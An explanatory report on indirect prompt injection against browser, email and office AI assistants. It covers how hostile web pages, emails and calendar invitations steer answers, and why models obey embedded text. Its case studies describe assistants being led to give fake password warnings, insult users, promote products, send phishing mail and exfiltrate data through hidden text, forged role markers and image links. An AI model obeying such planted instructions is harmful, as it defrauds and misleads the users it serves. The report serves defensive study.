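# Unsafe Outputs from Integrated AI Assistants Steered by Attacker-Controlled Content

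## What integrated assistants read and what counts as an unsafe output

An integrated assistant is a language-model assistant that is built into a browser, an email program or another product and receives the page, email or file the user is viewing. A language model is a program that writes text by continuing the text it receives. The assistant "reads" an email when the product places the email in the model's input. The full input for one answer is called the context, and it consists of the developer's instructions, the user's request, and any outside text and images the product has collected.

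Much of the outside material comes from strangers. Anyone can email a known address, post a product review or publish a web page. Attacker-controlled context is any part of the context that someone hostile to the user wrote or altered. It gives the attacker some influence over the assistant's answer without breaking into the user's computer or the assistant provider's servers.

### Products in use in late 2026

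Google added its assistant, Gemini, to the Chrome browser on September 18, 2025, at first for desktop users in the United States, according to *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews* (Rijo, 2026). Canada, India and New Zealand followed in March 2026, seven countries in Asia and the Pacific in April, and the United Kingdom in July. In October the feature reached Android phones in India, as Business Standard reported in *Google expands Gemini in Chrome with 'auto browse' in India*. Google's help page *Use Gemini in Chrome* now lists more than a hundred countries and territories, but the rollout is gradual and some users there do not have the feature yet. In November 2026 Google published a short guide to the feature, whose example is a request to summarize the customer reviews on a shop's product page, which are written by strangers, some of whom may have an interest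 in the sale.

Microsoft offers Copilot in Outlook, Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Teams, and in a sidebar of its Edge browser. Chief executive Satya Nadella said daily Copilot users grew nearly 50% over one quarter and more than fivefold over a year, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*. Those growth rates cover a family of tools that also write code, so they don't show how many people ask Copilot about their email. A migration can leave some Edge users without the sidebar for days, Windows Central's *Microsoft pushed Copilot hard in Edge, now some users can't access it* reported.

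OpenAI has taken the opposite course with its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which it released in October 2025 for Apple's macOS only and announced it would discontinue the following July. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said Atlas would stop working on August 9, 2026, and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. In BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026), a member of the browser team said OpenAI made the change because persuading people to switch browsers proved much harder than building features into the browser they already had. OpenAI has since given the assistant more to read. On October 27, MacRumors reported that OpenAI had let ChatGPT search and read iCloud Mail, Apple's email service.

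Perplexity's Comet browser remains in use. Two of its users sued Perplexity in late November 2026, alleging that Comet kept collecting the addresses of the sites they visited, for its assistant, after they had turned the collection off. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* (2026) reported the claim, which no court has yet tested. Anthropic has no browser of its own and offers its model, Claude, as a browser extension.

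### From request to display

Suppose a shop owner opens an email from an unknown supplier about a late delivery and asks the assistant to summarize it.

1. The product collects the message: the subject line, the body and perhaps the attachments.
2. The product joins the message to the developer's instructions and the user's request, and sends the whole to the model.
3. The model writes an answer as plain text.
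4. The renderer, which is the part of the product that turns the model's text into what the user sees, displays the answer in a panel beside the email.

The supplier's words enter when the product collects the message. They leave, copied or reworded, when the renderer displays the answer.

Microsoft describes much the same sequence for Copilot. An app such as Word passes on the user's prompt, and Copilot adds text from files or other content it has found, which Microsoft calls grounding. The model then responds, Copilot checks the response for safety, security and privacy, and the app receives the result. Microsoft's outline leaves out the developer's instructions. Connell explains in *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works* that the orchestrator, the software that coordinates the request, combines the user's prompt with a system prompt, hidden from the user, that contains the rules for the model's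 behavior.

A "summarize this email" request is the simplest case, because the user has at least chosen the email. Copilot can also search for material on its own. If the shop owner asks how her orders stand this week, Copilot may draw on emails, files, chats and meetings, possibly including a stranger's message she has never opened. Microsoft stresses that Copilot can refer only to work content that the user already has permission to see. That rule protects colleagues' files from prying, but it does little about hostile mail, because a user has permission to see everything in her own inbox.

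In Chrome, the choice of material is more visible, but the browser shares the content of the current tab by default. It does this when the user opens Gemini and at the start of each new chat, unless the user changes the setting. The user can also add up to ten other open tabs. An attacker who controls one of these pages can put text in the same context as the other pages and try to influence a comparison that covers all of them.

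Many assistants write their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting, links and images. A Markdown link consists of a label in square brackets followed by a web address in parentheses, and an image uses the same notation with an exclamation mark in front. The renderer, the software that displays the answer, turns a link into a clickable label such as "View invoice" and hides the address from the user. To display an image, it usually has to fetch a file from the address, which happens without a click. The same model output can therefore be harmful in a product that displays all links and images but harmless in one that shows links as bare text and blocks outside images.

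Display also removes some of the signs people use to judge a message. The supplier's email showed the sender's name and address. The summary appears in the assistant's panel, in the product's typeface, and without the sender's details unless the model includes them. Trust transfer is the claim that users trust an assistant's answer more than they would trust the same words in the original email or page. Only studies of users can settle whether they do.

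### Entry routes

An outsider's words can reach the context by at least seven routes:

- Visible text is the plainest of them, and covers the body of an email, an article, a review, a calendar invitation or a post on social media.
- Hidden text is present in the page or message but invisible to a person, for instance because the letters are white on a white ground or because the characters have no width.
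- Page metadata, such as a page's title, its description for search engines and its captions for blind readers, comes from whoever runs the site, and visitors seldom look at it.
- Web addresses can carry words of the link-maker's choosing after the name of the site.
- Images and screenshots can contain writing that a model picks up, including writing too small or too faint for the user to notice.
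- Shared files bring in whatever their authors put there, including pages, comments and spreadsheet cells that the user has not looked at.
- Stored memory, the notes that some assistants keep about a user between conversations, can bring an attacker's words back long after the user has deleted the email they came from.

Companies' own descriptions of their products reveal some of the less obvious routes by which content reaches an assistant. Venkat reports in *Chrome Now Warns Users When AI Mode Shares Tab Content With Google* that test versions of Chrome notify users that the contents and addresses of shared tabs go to Google when they ask questions in AI Mode, a Google search feature. Google's help page for Gemini in Chrome explains that when a user shares a tab containing a Google Doc, the assistant may fetch the entire document, including parts the tab does not show. These descriptions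 establish that the material reaches the model or the company's servers, but tests are needed to determine whether an attacker can exploit it.

One such test targeted browser history, which is similar to stored memory. Researchers from the security company Zenity built a web page that ran quickly through a series of addresses, filling the browser's history with visits the user had never made to pornographic sites or pages about embarrassing illnesses. SC Media (2026) reported from the Black Hat security conference in August that all five browser assistants the researchers examined were vulnerable. An assistant that summarizes the user's history would then give a false account of the user, based on a record that most people would assume was their own.

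### Injection, unsafe outputs and their neighbors

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model will read later, so that the model follows them instead of, or alongside, the user's request. It is called "indirect" because the attacker never types anything into the assistant. The instructions are in a page or file, and the model reads them when someone else asks about it.

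Companies define prompt injection differently. *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, published in June 2026 by the browser maker Brave, defines the attack as outside content inducing the model to follow the instructions in it. Google defines prompt injection more loosely, as an attempt to cause an unintended or harmful response, and includes cases where an attacker shares malicious content that the user then unknowingly refers to in a request. A failed attempt counts under Google's definition but not under Brave's, so comparing two companies' counts of "injections" requires knowing which definition each one uses.

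An unsafe output is an answer shown to the user that is fraudulent, false, dangerous to follow, covertly promotional, abusive, or misleading by what it omits. Injection is a method and an unsafe output is a result, and either can occur without the other. A model may ignore the hidden instructions and summarize the email faithfully. Or a page may contain no instructions at all, only a lie in ordinary prose, which the assistant repeats in its summary. (Why models obey or repeat such text is a separate matter from what to call the result.)

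A hijacked action is something the assistant does, as opposed to something it displays. The Zenity researchers got Gemini in Chrome to delete servers rented from Amazon, and the Claude extension to send phishing emails without the user's knowledge. Neither attack depended on the user believing a false answer. Brave's report describes a test of each kind of output. In one, Brave asked Tabstack, a Mozilla service through which AI agents use the web, to summarize a page containing hidden instructions. The agent went to the attacker's form, filled in the conversation so far and submitted it. The other test targeted Cotypist, a program for Apple computers that suggests the next words as a person types. An instruction in a local document led Cotypist to suggest "banana" in the middle of a sentence about the weather in London, though the user still had to press a key to accept the word.

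Brave calls the second kind of risk more manageable because a person has to act on the suggestion before it has any effect. That is plainly right for a stray fruit. It is less clear for an answer the user cannot check, such as a phone number or a medicine dose, because the user may do what the answer recommends. The two kinds can also occur together. In the Tabstack test, the hidden text directed the agent to present a message from the attacker's page as the summary, so that the user would have had something to read while the data was being sent out.

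Ordinary model error is harder to distinguish from an unsafe output caused by an attacker, since the wording can be identical. Microsoft warns that Copilot can give outdated answers if the user points it to an old website or an earlier version of a file. If the shop owner gets last year's price for that reason, nobody has attacked her. An investigator can look for the cause by removing the suspect text from the context and asking again. If the false statement disappears, the text probably produced it, but a single repetition proves little because a model's answers vary between runs. The shop owner sees only one answer, so she cannot make that comparison.

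### Kinds of harm

The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and phishing | The answer passes for a message from a trusted company or person, in order to obtain money, passwords or other personal information | A summary of a newsletter ends with a notice that the user's mailbox is locked and a "support" number that rings at the attacker's desk |
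| False facts | The answer contains an untrue statement that the attacker wants the user to believe | An assistant gives the wrong closing date for a grant, taken from a page by a rival applicant |
| Dangerous guidance | The answer contains advice that would injure someone or destroy property or data if the user followed it | A summary of a recipe for preserved beans gives a boiling time too short to make them safe |
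| Covert promotion | The answer favors a product or cause for its sponsor's benefit, without disclosing the influence | A comparison of four sleeping bags puts one brand first because of praise hidden in its product page |
| Abusive content | The answer contains insults, threats or obscene material | A summary of a school circular calls the parent who asked for it a vulgar name |
| Omission or a cover story | The answer leaves out something the user needed to know, or gives an innocent account that conceals it | A summary of a contract skips the clause on automatic renewal |

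These kinds of unsafe output overlap. A fake support notice is also a false statement, and a biased comparison may rest on invented test results. When an answer fits two descriptions, it is usually better to classify it by the attacker's aim.

Covert promotion and omission are the hardest to judge because every sentence in the answer can be true. All summaries leave things out. An omission is unsafe when the missing point would have changed what the user did, and it is part of an attack when someone's text caused it. Checking the answer alone will not reveal the omission, so the checker also needs the original document. By contrast, Google says Gemini sometimes excludes malicious content as a protection, answers from the rest, and may also warn the user. A user who sees the warning knows to go back to the source.

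An unsafe output can also be a means of data theft. Hidden instructions in an email can direct the model to include a link or an image in its answer, with an address that contains something private from the context, such as a login code from another message. If the user clicks the link, the browser sends the code to the attacker's server as part of the address. With an image, the renderer may send the code just by trying to load the picture. This counts as an unsafe output even if the surrounding text is an accurate summary, because the displayed answer carries the data out and a change to the renderer can stop it. The form that the Tabstack agent filled in counts as data theft instead, because the data left through an action and would have left even if the user had seen no answer.

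## Why a model obeys or repeats text it was only asked to read

When the shop owner asks for a summary of the supplier's email, the model receives text from the developer, the shop owner and the supplier. The product's software assembled that text, so it has a record of which part came from whom. Much of that information never reaches the model in a form that forces it to treat the parts differently.

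### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. After the product joins the three texts end to end, a program called a tokenizer converts the result into one list of tokens. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token in later calculations. In a standard model, this lookup depends only on the token, so "send" has the same embedding in the developer's rules as in the supplier's email.

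Instructions and ordinary messages share most of their vocabulary. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, compared collections of developers' instructions with 50,000 user messages. Depending on the tokenizer, 61.5% to 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the instructions also appeared in the messages.

The model writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The complete answer is a sample from

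p(answer | system, user, document)

where "system" stands for the developer's instructions and the bar means "given". The commas make it look as if the model had three separate inputs. In fact it computes p(answer | x), where x is the single sequence that results from joining them. Nothing in this expression marks the document as data. Any token in x can raise or lower the probability of any token in the answer, whoever wrote it.

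A model has to use the supplier's email to summarize it, so blocking the email's influence entirely is not a solution. The email should supply the content of the answer without changing the task. But both kinds of influence pass through the same mechanism, called attention, in which the model computes each new token from weighted mixtures of what came earlier in the sequence.

### What role markers and training add

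Developers add role markers to the sequence. These are special tokens that label a stretch of text as the developer's, the user's, the model's own or a tool's. Web pages and files usually arrive as tool output. Developers also train the model on example conversations to follow requests inside the user's markers and to use text inside the tool markers as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trace the markers to a formatting trick. Early models might continue an unlabeled question with another question, so people labeled the turns by hand to get an answer.

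Markers and training make a model less likely to follow an order embedded in a page. In an invented example, the model follows the order in 40 of 100 samples without them and in 1 of 100 with them. The product is much safer, but the answer is still sampled from the same kind of expression, with the markers as extra tokens in x. No separate program checks who wrote a sentence and prevents it from acting as a request. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise treats markers and warnings as useful engineering, but says they "do not create a hard security boundary". An attacker can also type counterfeit markers into a page. A product can remove those, but it can't remove every ordinary sentence that sounds like a user's request.

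Models sometimes fail to separate pasted text from the user's own words even when nobody is attacking. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, built 300 editing requests in which a user pastes some text and then types a stray remark below it, for instance about having slept badly. The model should edit the pasted text and leave the remark out. When only a line break separated the two, all 20 models sometimes included the remark in the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. An extra blank line didn't significantly reduce the error rate in any model. Explicit markers around the pasted text reduced it in 19 of the 20 models, for example from 19% to 2% in Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32% to 11.7% in GPT-5.6 Sol.

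When the researchers also told the models to leave out anything beyond the markers, the rate for both of those models fell to zero. That is a good result on 300 harmless cases, but nobody in the experiment was searching for wording that would get past the markers and the instruction. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code uses a version of this remedy. Since September 2026, its chat box in one popular code editor has marked longer pastes so the model can tell them from typed text.

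Panthi and colleagues also tried remarks that suited the pasted material, such as a programmer's comment after a piece of code. Without markers, Opus 4.8 absorbed these in 56% of cases. This suggests that models judge where text came from partly by what it resembles, although the remarks differed in meaning as well as style, so style may not explain the whole effect.

### Two routes to the same false answer

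An attacker can get a false answer from a model by giving it an order or by giving it false information. Suppose a traveler who has missed the last ferry opens a page about the service and asks the assistant which number to call. The ferry company's number ends in 20, but the attacker controls the page and wants the traveler to call a number ending in 77.

In one version of the page, the visible text gives the correct number, and a hidden sentence instructs any assistant to give the fraudster's number instead. If the model treats that sentence as a request, it obeys someone who has no right to instruct it, and the traveler gets the number ending in 77.

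In the other version, the page states that the ferry company's number ends in 77, with no hidden text and no instructions to the model. The model finds the number and reports it, as the traveler asked.

Now imagine a model that ignores every embedded order. Adding an order to an honest page would make no difference to its answers:

p(answer | system, user, honest page + order) = p(answer | system, user, honest page)

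A model that ignores all orders from strangers gives the traveler the correct number from the page with the hidden sentence. That resistance doesn't protect the traveler from the page with the false number, because a model reading a page for a number has to base its answer on the number there. Unless it has another source, it gives the traveler the fraudster's number.

The two versions call for different defenses. A defense against the hidden order can look for a sentence that addresses the assistant or tries to change its task. That doesn't work for the false number, because the same sentence with the right digits would be ordinary on the ferry company's own site. To catch the lie, the assistant needs information from outside the page, such as a second source or a record of who owns the site.

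Cautious wording is a weaker remedy. The assistant could attribute the phone number to the page instead of asserting it, but a traveler who wants to get home will probably call it anyway. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026), a study of generated text reused as input for later answers, found more complete false claims in the output even as the wording endorsed them less.

Having the model correct its source can also conflict with the user's request. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classifies ways a summary can depart from a document that makes a false claim, such as weakening "confirmed" to "claims" or inserting a word like "debunked" into what should be a neutral summary. Someone studying a rival's pamphlet wants to know what it claims, true or not, while the traveler wants a number that works. Both might ask for "the main points of this page", so a model that always corrects its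 source, or never does, will fail one of them.

Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, labelled supplied text as, for instance, an instruction or an example. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the choice of label changed the rate at which models adopted misleading content by 56 to 84 percentage points, though the effect was weaker on other tasks. If an attacker can supply such a label, a model may be more likely to adopt a false statement even without an explicit order to repeat it.

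### Measuring the separation of instructions from data

Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023 but did not measure how well models separate instructions from data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) defined this separation and provided a test for it. The results cover models from 2024 and are now out of date, but researchers still use the measure.

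The definition treats a model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction and some data, whose output is a probability distribution over answers. Take a task s, a piece of data d and a probe x, which is a short, unrelated extra task. Put the probe with the data, then with the instruction, and compare the two distributions:

sep(g) = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

D is any measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the average covers many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that joined its two inputs would receive the same sequence both times and score zero, while one that carried out the probe only when it came with the instruction would score high.

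Nobody can compute this score exactly, because the number of possible answers is too large. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose probes with a telltale answer, which they call a witness. In one test, the task is to judge whether a paragraph about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" is very unlikely to appear in the output unless the model has answered the probe. The practical score is

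separation = (probes carried out in the instruction but not in the data) ÷ (probes carried out in the instruction)

If a model carries out 80 of 100 probes when they are placed in the instruction, and also carries out 20 of those 80 when they are placed in the data, its separation score is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. Its utility score, the share of probes it carries out when they are in the instruction, is 80%.

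On 9,160 such tests, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% for separation. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. A prompt explaining which part was data raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, but it still followed hundreds of probes. GPT-4 had also helped generate the tests. Further training raised the average score of the seven models the researchers could modify to 95.5%, but reduced their average utility from 67.8% to 50%.

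A high score can hide a different failure, because the witness is absent whether the model handles the probe as part of the text or silently drops it. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) introduces a test in which the output differs depending on whether the model executes, processes or ignores the embedded text. The difference matters to someone who asks for a translation of a suspicious email, because dropping its strangest sentence would remove the best evidence of fraud. Neither test covers the ferry page with the false number, because that page contains no embedded task.

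### How models represent the source of a text

Scores based on a model's answers can't show whether the model failed to recognize where a sentence came from, or recognized it and followed the sentence anyway. To investigate this, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to predict which markers surrounded a passage. Because the text was always the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

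The researchers then tested real conversations with the wrong markers. In four models, text written by users still scored between 76% and 88% as user text when it was wrapped in the markers for tool output, and it never scored above 20% as tool output. Writing style outweighed the marker. A web page creates the same mismatch when it contains a hidden sentence that sounds like a user's request.

The score also predicted whether the model would obey the embedded request. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to get an assistant to upload a private file while it was summarizing a web page. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the embedded request scored lowest as user text, and 70% of the time when it scored highest. These figures measure hijacked actions, not false answers, but they are good evidence that mistaking the source of a request contributes to obeying it.

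The evidence from Ye and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that the models' internal representations contain no boundary between roles. They tested models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and left larger ones to future work. Pant and colleagues found a partial separation inside a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The statistical distance between instructions and user messages rose from 0.61 at the embeddings to 0.91 in an early layer, then fell to 0.76 by the last layer they measured. But the instructions and user messages differed in style as well as source, so the model may have been separating styles of writing.

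Ye and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that an enthusiastic product page might make the model more enthusiastic and so more likely to recommend a purchase. This would be covert promotion without an order or a false statement.

### Whether the flaw can be removed

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never eliminate prompt injection. He reasoned that a model processes instructions and data as a single sequence and only predicts the next token, without distinguishing between the two. Current defenses, he wrote, try to impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it.

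He makes a comparison with SQL, the language that programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's entry, such as a surname, into a database command, and an attacker types an entry that contains their own command. With parameterized queries, the program fixes the command in advance, leaves a gap for the surname, and passes the surname separately as a value, so the surname can't change the command.

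Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in that a stranger's data acts as an instruction. But the defense against SQL injection does not carry over to language models, as David C argues. SQL has a strict grammar, and the database can settle what the command is before it handles the value. A language model takes its task in ordinary prose and has no separate stage that settles the task before the email can affect it.

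A parameterized SQL query keeps data from changing the command, but it doesn't check whether the data is true. If a fraudster registers the wrong number for the ferry company, a secure database will still return it to everyone who looks it up. An exact equivalent for language models would therefore stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in the text it reads, but not from repeating false claims in that text.

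David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that an outsider can always trick it into misusing. He advises developers to limit the damage and avoid using a model where they can't accept the remaining risk. He writes that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper fix.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about defending the agent in its Atlas browser. The company described the problem as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", compared it to online scams, and said the nature of the attack makes firm guarantees difficult. The comparison to scams fits the ferry lie better than the comparison to SQL does, because a person can know exactly who is speaking and still believe a false number.

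Pant and colleagues try to turn the pessimism into a theorem. Suppose an observer must guess from a model's internal state whether a piece of text is trusted, and half of all pieces are. The lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of states and 1 if the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best guesser is wrong 5% of the time. The authors add that training covers a finite number of phrasings while an attacker has an endless supply. They conclude that no defense working only inside the shared calculation can guarantee perfect control.

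The proof is narrower than that conclusion suggests. The embeddings obviously overlap because the same words occur in both kinds of text, but the authors only assume that the later states, which take account of context, overlap too. They also show only that training cannot guarantee safety on an unseen phrasing, not that an attack will succeed. The theorem covers decisions such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool, but not whether a summary is true.

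*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives another impossibility proof, for programs that rewrite prompts before the model receives them. Such a program can't make every output safe if it also leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. The prompt it must fail on lies exactly on the threshold between safe and unsafe, so this part of the proof doesn't show that a clearly harmful prompt would get through. The result also doesn't apply to systems that can reject a prompt outright.

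### Changing how the model receives data

Some researchers reply that the single sequence is a design choice. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the embeddings of outside material before the model processes them. It splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The word "send" then has one embedding in the user's request and another in the supplier's email. The product applies the rotation according to where the text came from, and nothing the supplier writes can undo it.

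This raised separation scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over ordinary versions of the same models that had markers and a prompt explaining them, with little loss of usefulness in most cases. To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers gave the embedded probes the unrotated embeddings that instructions receive, and the model carried out the probes almost twice as often.

Pant and colleagues count ASIDE among the designs their theorem does not cover, which seems too generous. The attacker cannot forge the rotation, which is an advantage over markers, but the rotated tokens still pass through the same attention as all other tokens, and the model has to learn from training what the rotation means. In Llama 3.1 8B, internal activity associated with instructions appeared on 39% of the embedded probes' tokens in the ordinary version and 15% with ASIDE. Attacks became less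 frequent on most of the benchmarks but did not stop.

The method also requires knowing the source of every token. An email program has that information, but it is lost when a user copies a stranger's message into their own request. Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, so it is still unknown how well the method works in long conversations or in the largest commercial models.

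Stricter designs would process trusted and untrusted text in separate parts of the model, or leave decisions about permissions to an outside program. Such a program can block an email because sending is a distinct event that needs approval. It is less able to prevent harm from a wrong digit in a summary the user requested. Rotation has the same limit because the false ferry number is correctly labeled as data and the traveler asked the model to report it.

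## Demonstrations against email and workplace assistants

A model that follows an attacker's instructions in laboratory tests may still be safe inside a product, because the product can filter emails before the model reads them and check its answers afterwards. Security researchers therefore also test finished products. They put instructions in an email, a calendar invitation or a file, ask the assistant an ordinary question and record what it displays.

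One such recording proves that the failure is possible in that version of the product. It doesn't show how often the failure happens. If an assistant follows the planted instruction in a share p of attempts, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, a researcher who tries 60 times has a 95% chance of recording at least one success, and if p is 95%, the first attempt will usually succeed. The two recordings look the same, and the researchers in the four main cases below published no success rates. When p is 5%, 20 attempts will all fail 36% of the time, so a few failed attempts after an update don't show that the update worked.

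### False warnings in email summaries

In July 2025, 0DIN, a program founded by Mozilla that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI systems, published an attack on Gemini for Workspace, the version of Google's assistant in Gmail and the company's office programs. *Google Gemini G-Suite Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (0DIN, 2025) credits the discovery to a researcher using the name blurrylogic, and *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) explains how the attack worked.

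The attacker writes an ordinary email and adds an instruction in white or size-zero text, so the recipient can't see it. When the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", Gemini receives the email's underlying code, including the hidden instruction. It then ends its summary with a warning that the recipient's Gmail password has been compromised and a phone number to call, which in a real attack would be answered by a fraudster. The email needs no link or attachment, and Figueroa argues that spam filters would find only harmless prose in it.

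The hidden text posed as an order from an administrator. According to Figueroa, Gemini gave such an order higher priority than the rest of the email. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer the source of a text partly from its style. However, Figueroa didn't compare the disguised order with a plain one, so the disguise may have been unnecessary.

A reporter for Information Age repeated the attack and extended it in two ways, according to Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI*. The reporter got Gemini to display a link in the false warning, where 0DIN's example had a phone number. The attack also worked in the summaries that Gmail generates automatically for longer email threads, so some recipients wouldn't have had to ask for a summary. An outsider repeating the attack is better evidence than more screenshots from the discoverer would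 have been, but the reporter also gave no success rate.

Google said it had no evidence that anyone had used the method in a real attack. A week after the disclosure, Johnivan (2025) reported in *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini's Email Summaries* that neither the discoverer nor 0DIN had seen a verified case either. Google's statement deserves some weight because Google runs Gmail and can look for hidden instructions on a scale that nobody else can. But it describes what Google knew in July 2025, and the fraud itself would have taken place over the phone, so a victim who called the number might never have connected the loss with an email summary.

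*New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation* (Martin and Yeung, 2024) had already shown that similar attacks through emails and documents could manipulate an earlier version of Gemini. Figueroa found that the technique still worked despite the defenses Google had published since then. Google responded to the 2025 report by saying that Gemini removes suspicious links from email summaries, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025), but removing links leaves phone numbers in place. Google now describes excluding malicious messages, which would stop both versions of the warning whenever the detection works.

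### One email, three Copilot surfaces

Microsoft lets users ask Copilot about an email in several places. The security company Permiso tested three: the Summarize button in Outlook, which puts a summary at the top of the message; the Copilot chat pane beside the message; and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's program for chat and meetings. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published in March 2026, concludes that the three behave like different products with different safeguards.

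Permiso began with a short email that contained little besides an obvious order to add a catchphrase to the answer. Outlook's Summarize button detected the order and refused to produce a summary. The researchers then surrounded the order with more of the text one would expect in a business email, and the results diverged:

- The Summarize button sometimes produced a normal summary and ignored the order, but at other times fragments of the planted text appeared in the summary.
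- The Outlook pane usually ignored the order or refused to answer. In some email programs, however, it complied.
- Copilot in Teams wrote a normal summary and added the attacker's text at the end.

So an employee who opened the longer email could get a refusal in the Outlook pane and the attacker's words in Teams. Permiso expects people to settle on whichever surface gives them an answer. If so, people refused on one surface might switch to one more vulnerable to the attack, but Permiso didn't observe any users.

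Permiso next replaced the catchphrase with a fake security alert, so the summary ended with a warning about a sign-in from an unknown device and a prominent link for securing the account. The email's sender wrote the alert, but it looked like a notice from Microsoft. Underhill (2026) reported in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* that, according to Andi Ahmeti, who found the flaw, people's distrust of suspicious emails doesn't carry over to an assistant's summary. A test on Copilot alone can't confirm this trust transfer claim.

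Permiso could see only the results, so its tests don't explain why the surfaces behaved differently. Each surface may collect the email in a different form, give the model different rules or check the answer differently. The effect of the longer email is also hard to interpret because the researchers changed its length and realism together. A detector that judges the message as a whole might miss one suspicious sentence among many harmless ones, or the model might respond differently when the attacker's instruction comes with something to summarize. To separate these explanations, Permiso would have needed to change one feature at a time and count the results over many runs.

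Without those counts, even the ranking of the surfaces is uncertain. Teams was the most compliant in Permiso's tests, but a handful of runs could produce that order by chance. The failure itself is much better established, since Permiso says Microsoft reproduced it within days of the report and finished rolling out fixes in March 2026.

### Abuse and promotion through a calendar

Unlike a fraudster, an attacker with a grudge may not care whether the user believes the assistant, as long as the user hears it. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that a calendar invitation could make Google's assistants abusive. The paper describes fourteen attack scenarios. Ten involve data theft or hijacked actions, such as opening the windows in a user's apartment, and the other four concern what the assistant tells the user.

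An attacker needs only the victim's email address to send a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. If the victim's settings allow it, the event appears in their calendar without their accepting it. The instructions have no effect until the victim asks the assistant about upcoming events, which brings the title into its context. The researchers' titles imitated the markers that close a list of events, so the assistant could mistake the text that followed for something other than calendar data.

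In the abusive case, a user asked Google Assistant about upcoming meetings. The assistant read aloud a false message that medical tests had found a disease, said it hated the user and their family, and encouraged suicide. Nassi and colleagues rate the effect on the user's safety as moderate because the harm is mainly psychological. That rating seems too low for a user already at risk of suicide, and an attacker who knows the victim could target such a person.

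The promotional case took one more turn of conversation. The user asked about the calendar and then thanked the assistant, which replied by recommending that the user invest in a project on the fundraising site Kickstarter and showing a link to it. Because the advice appears after the calendar question has been answered, the user has no obvious reason to suspect that it came from an invitation.

The link led to a real Kickstarter page, so the demonstration shows covert promotion rather than fraud. Nassi and colleagues argue that an attacker could use the same technique to display a link to a fake login page. This is a reasonable inference, because the model would only have to copy a different address. But Google may block some addresses, and Kickstarter is a well-known site, so this result doesn't prove that a phishing link would have appeared. The paper's fourth scenario, disinformation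 through the assistant's stored memory, relies on an earlier demonstration by another researcher.

The paper is also inconsistent about where the instructions were placed. In its description of the experiments, they are in invitation titles, but its summary table lists a Google Doc as the source for the same cases. An attacker could control either one, but the first attack requires the user to ask about today's meetings, while the second requires them to ask about a stranger's document, which is less likely.

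In its response, Google called the techniques theoretical, which is odd because the researchers ran and filmed the attacks on working products, though only on their own accounts. Google also said it had added several defenses and tested them against the original attacks and many variations. Some of these defenses, such as asking the user to confirm a risky action, can't stop the assistant from delivering an insult, because it can speak without confirmation. A classifier that removes hostile instructions before the model receives them could stop both insults and risky actions.

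Another company, Miggo Security, later found a way past the defenses. In its test, described in Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026), a user asked Gemini whether a Saturday was free, and Gemini answered that it was. Gemini had also followed instructions in an invitation's description and copied a summary of the user's private meetings into a new event that the attacker could read. The theft was a hijacked action, but the displayed answer helped conceal it by giving the user what they had asked for and no reason to look further. Google has since blocked this attack too.

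### Bad advice about code

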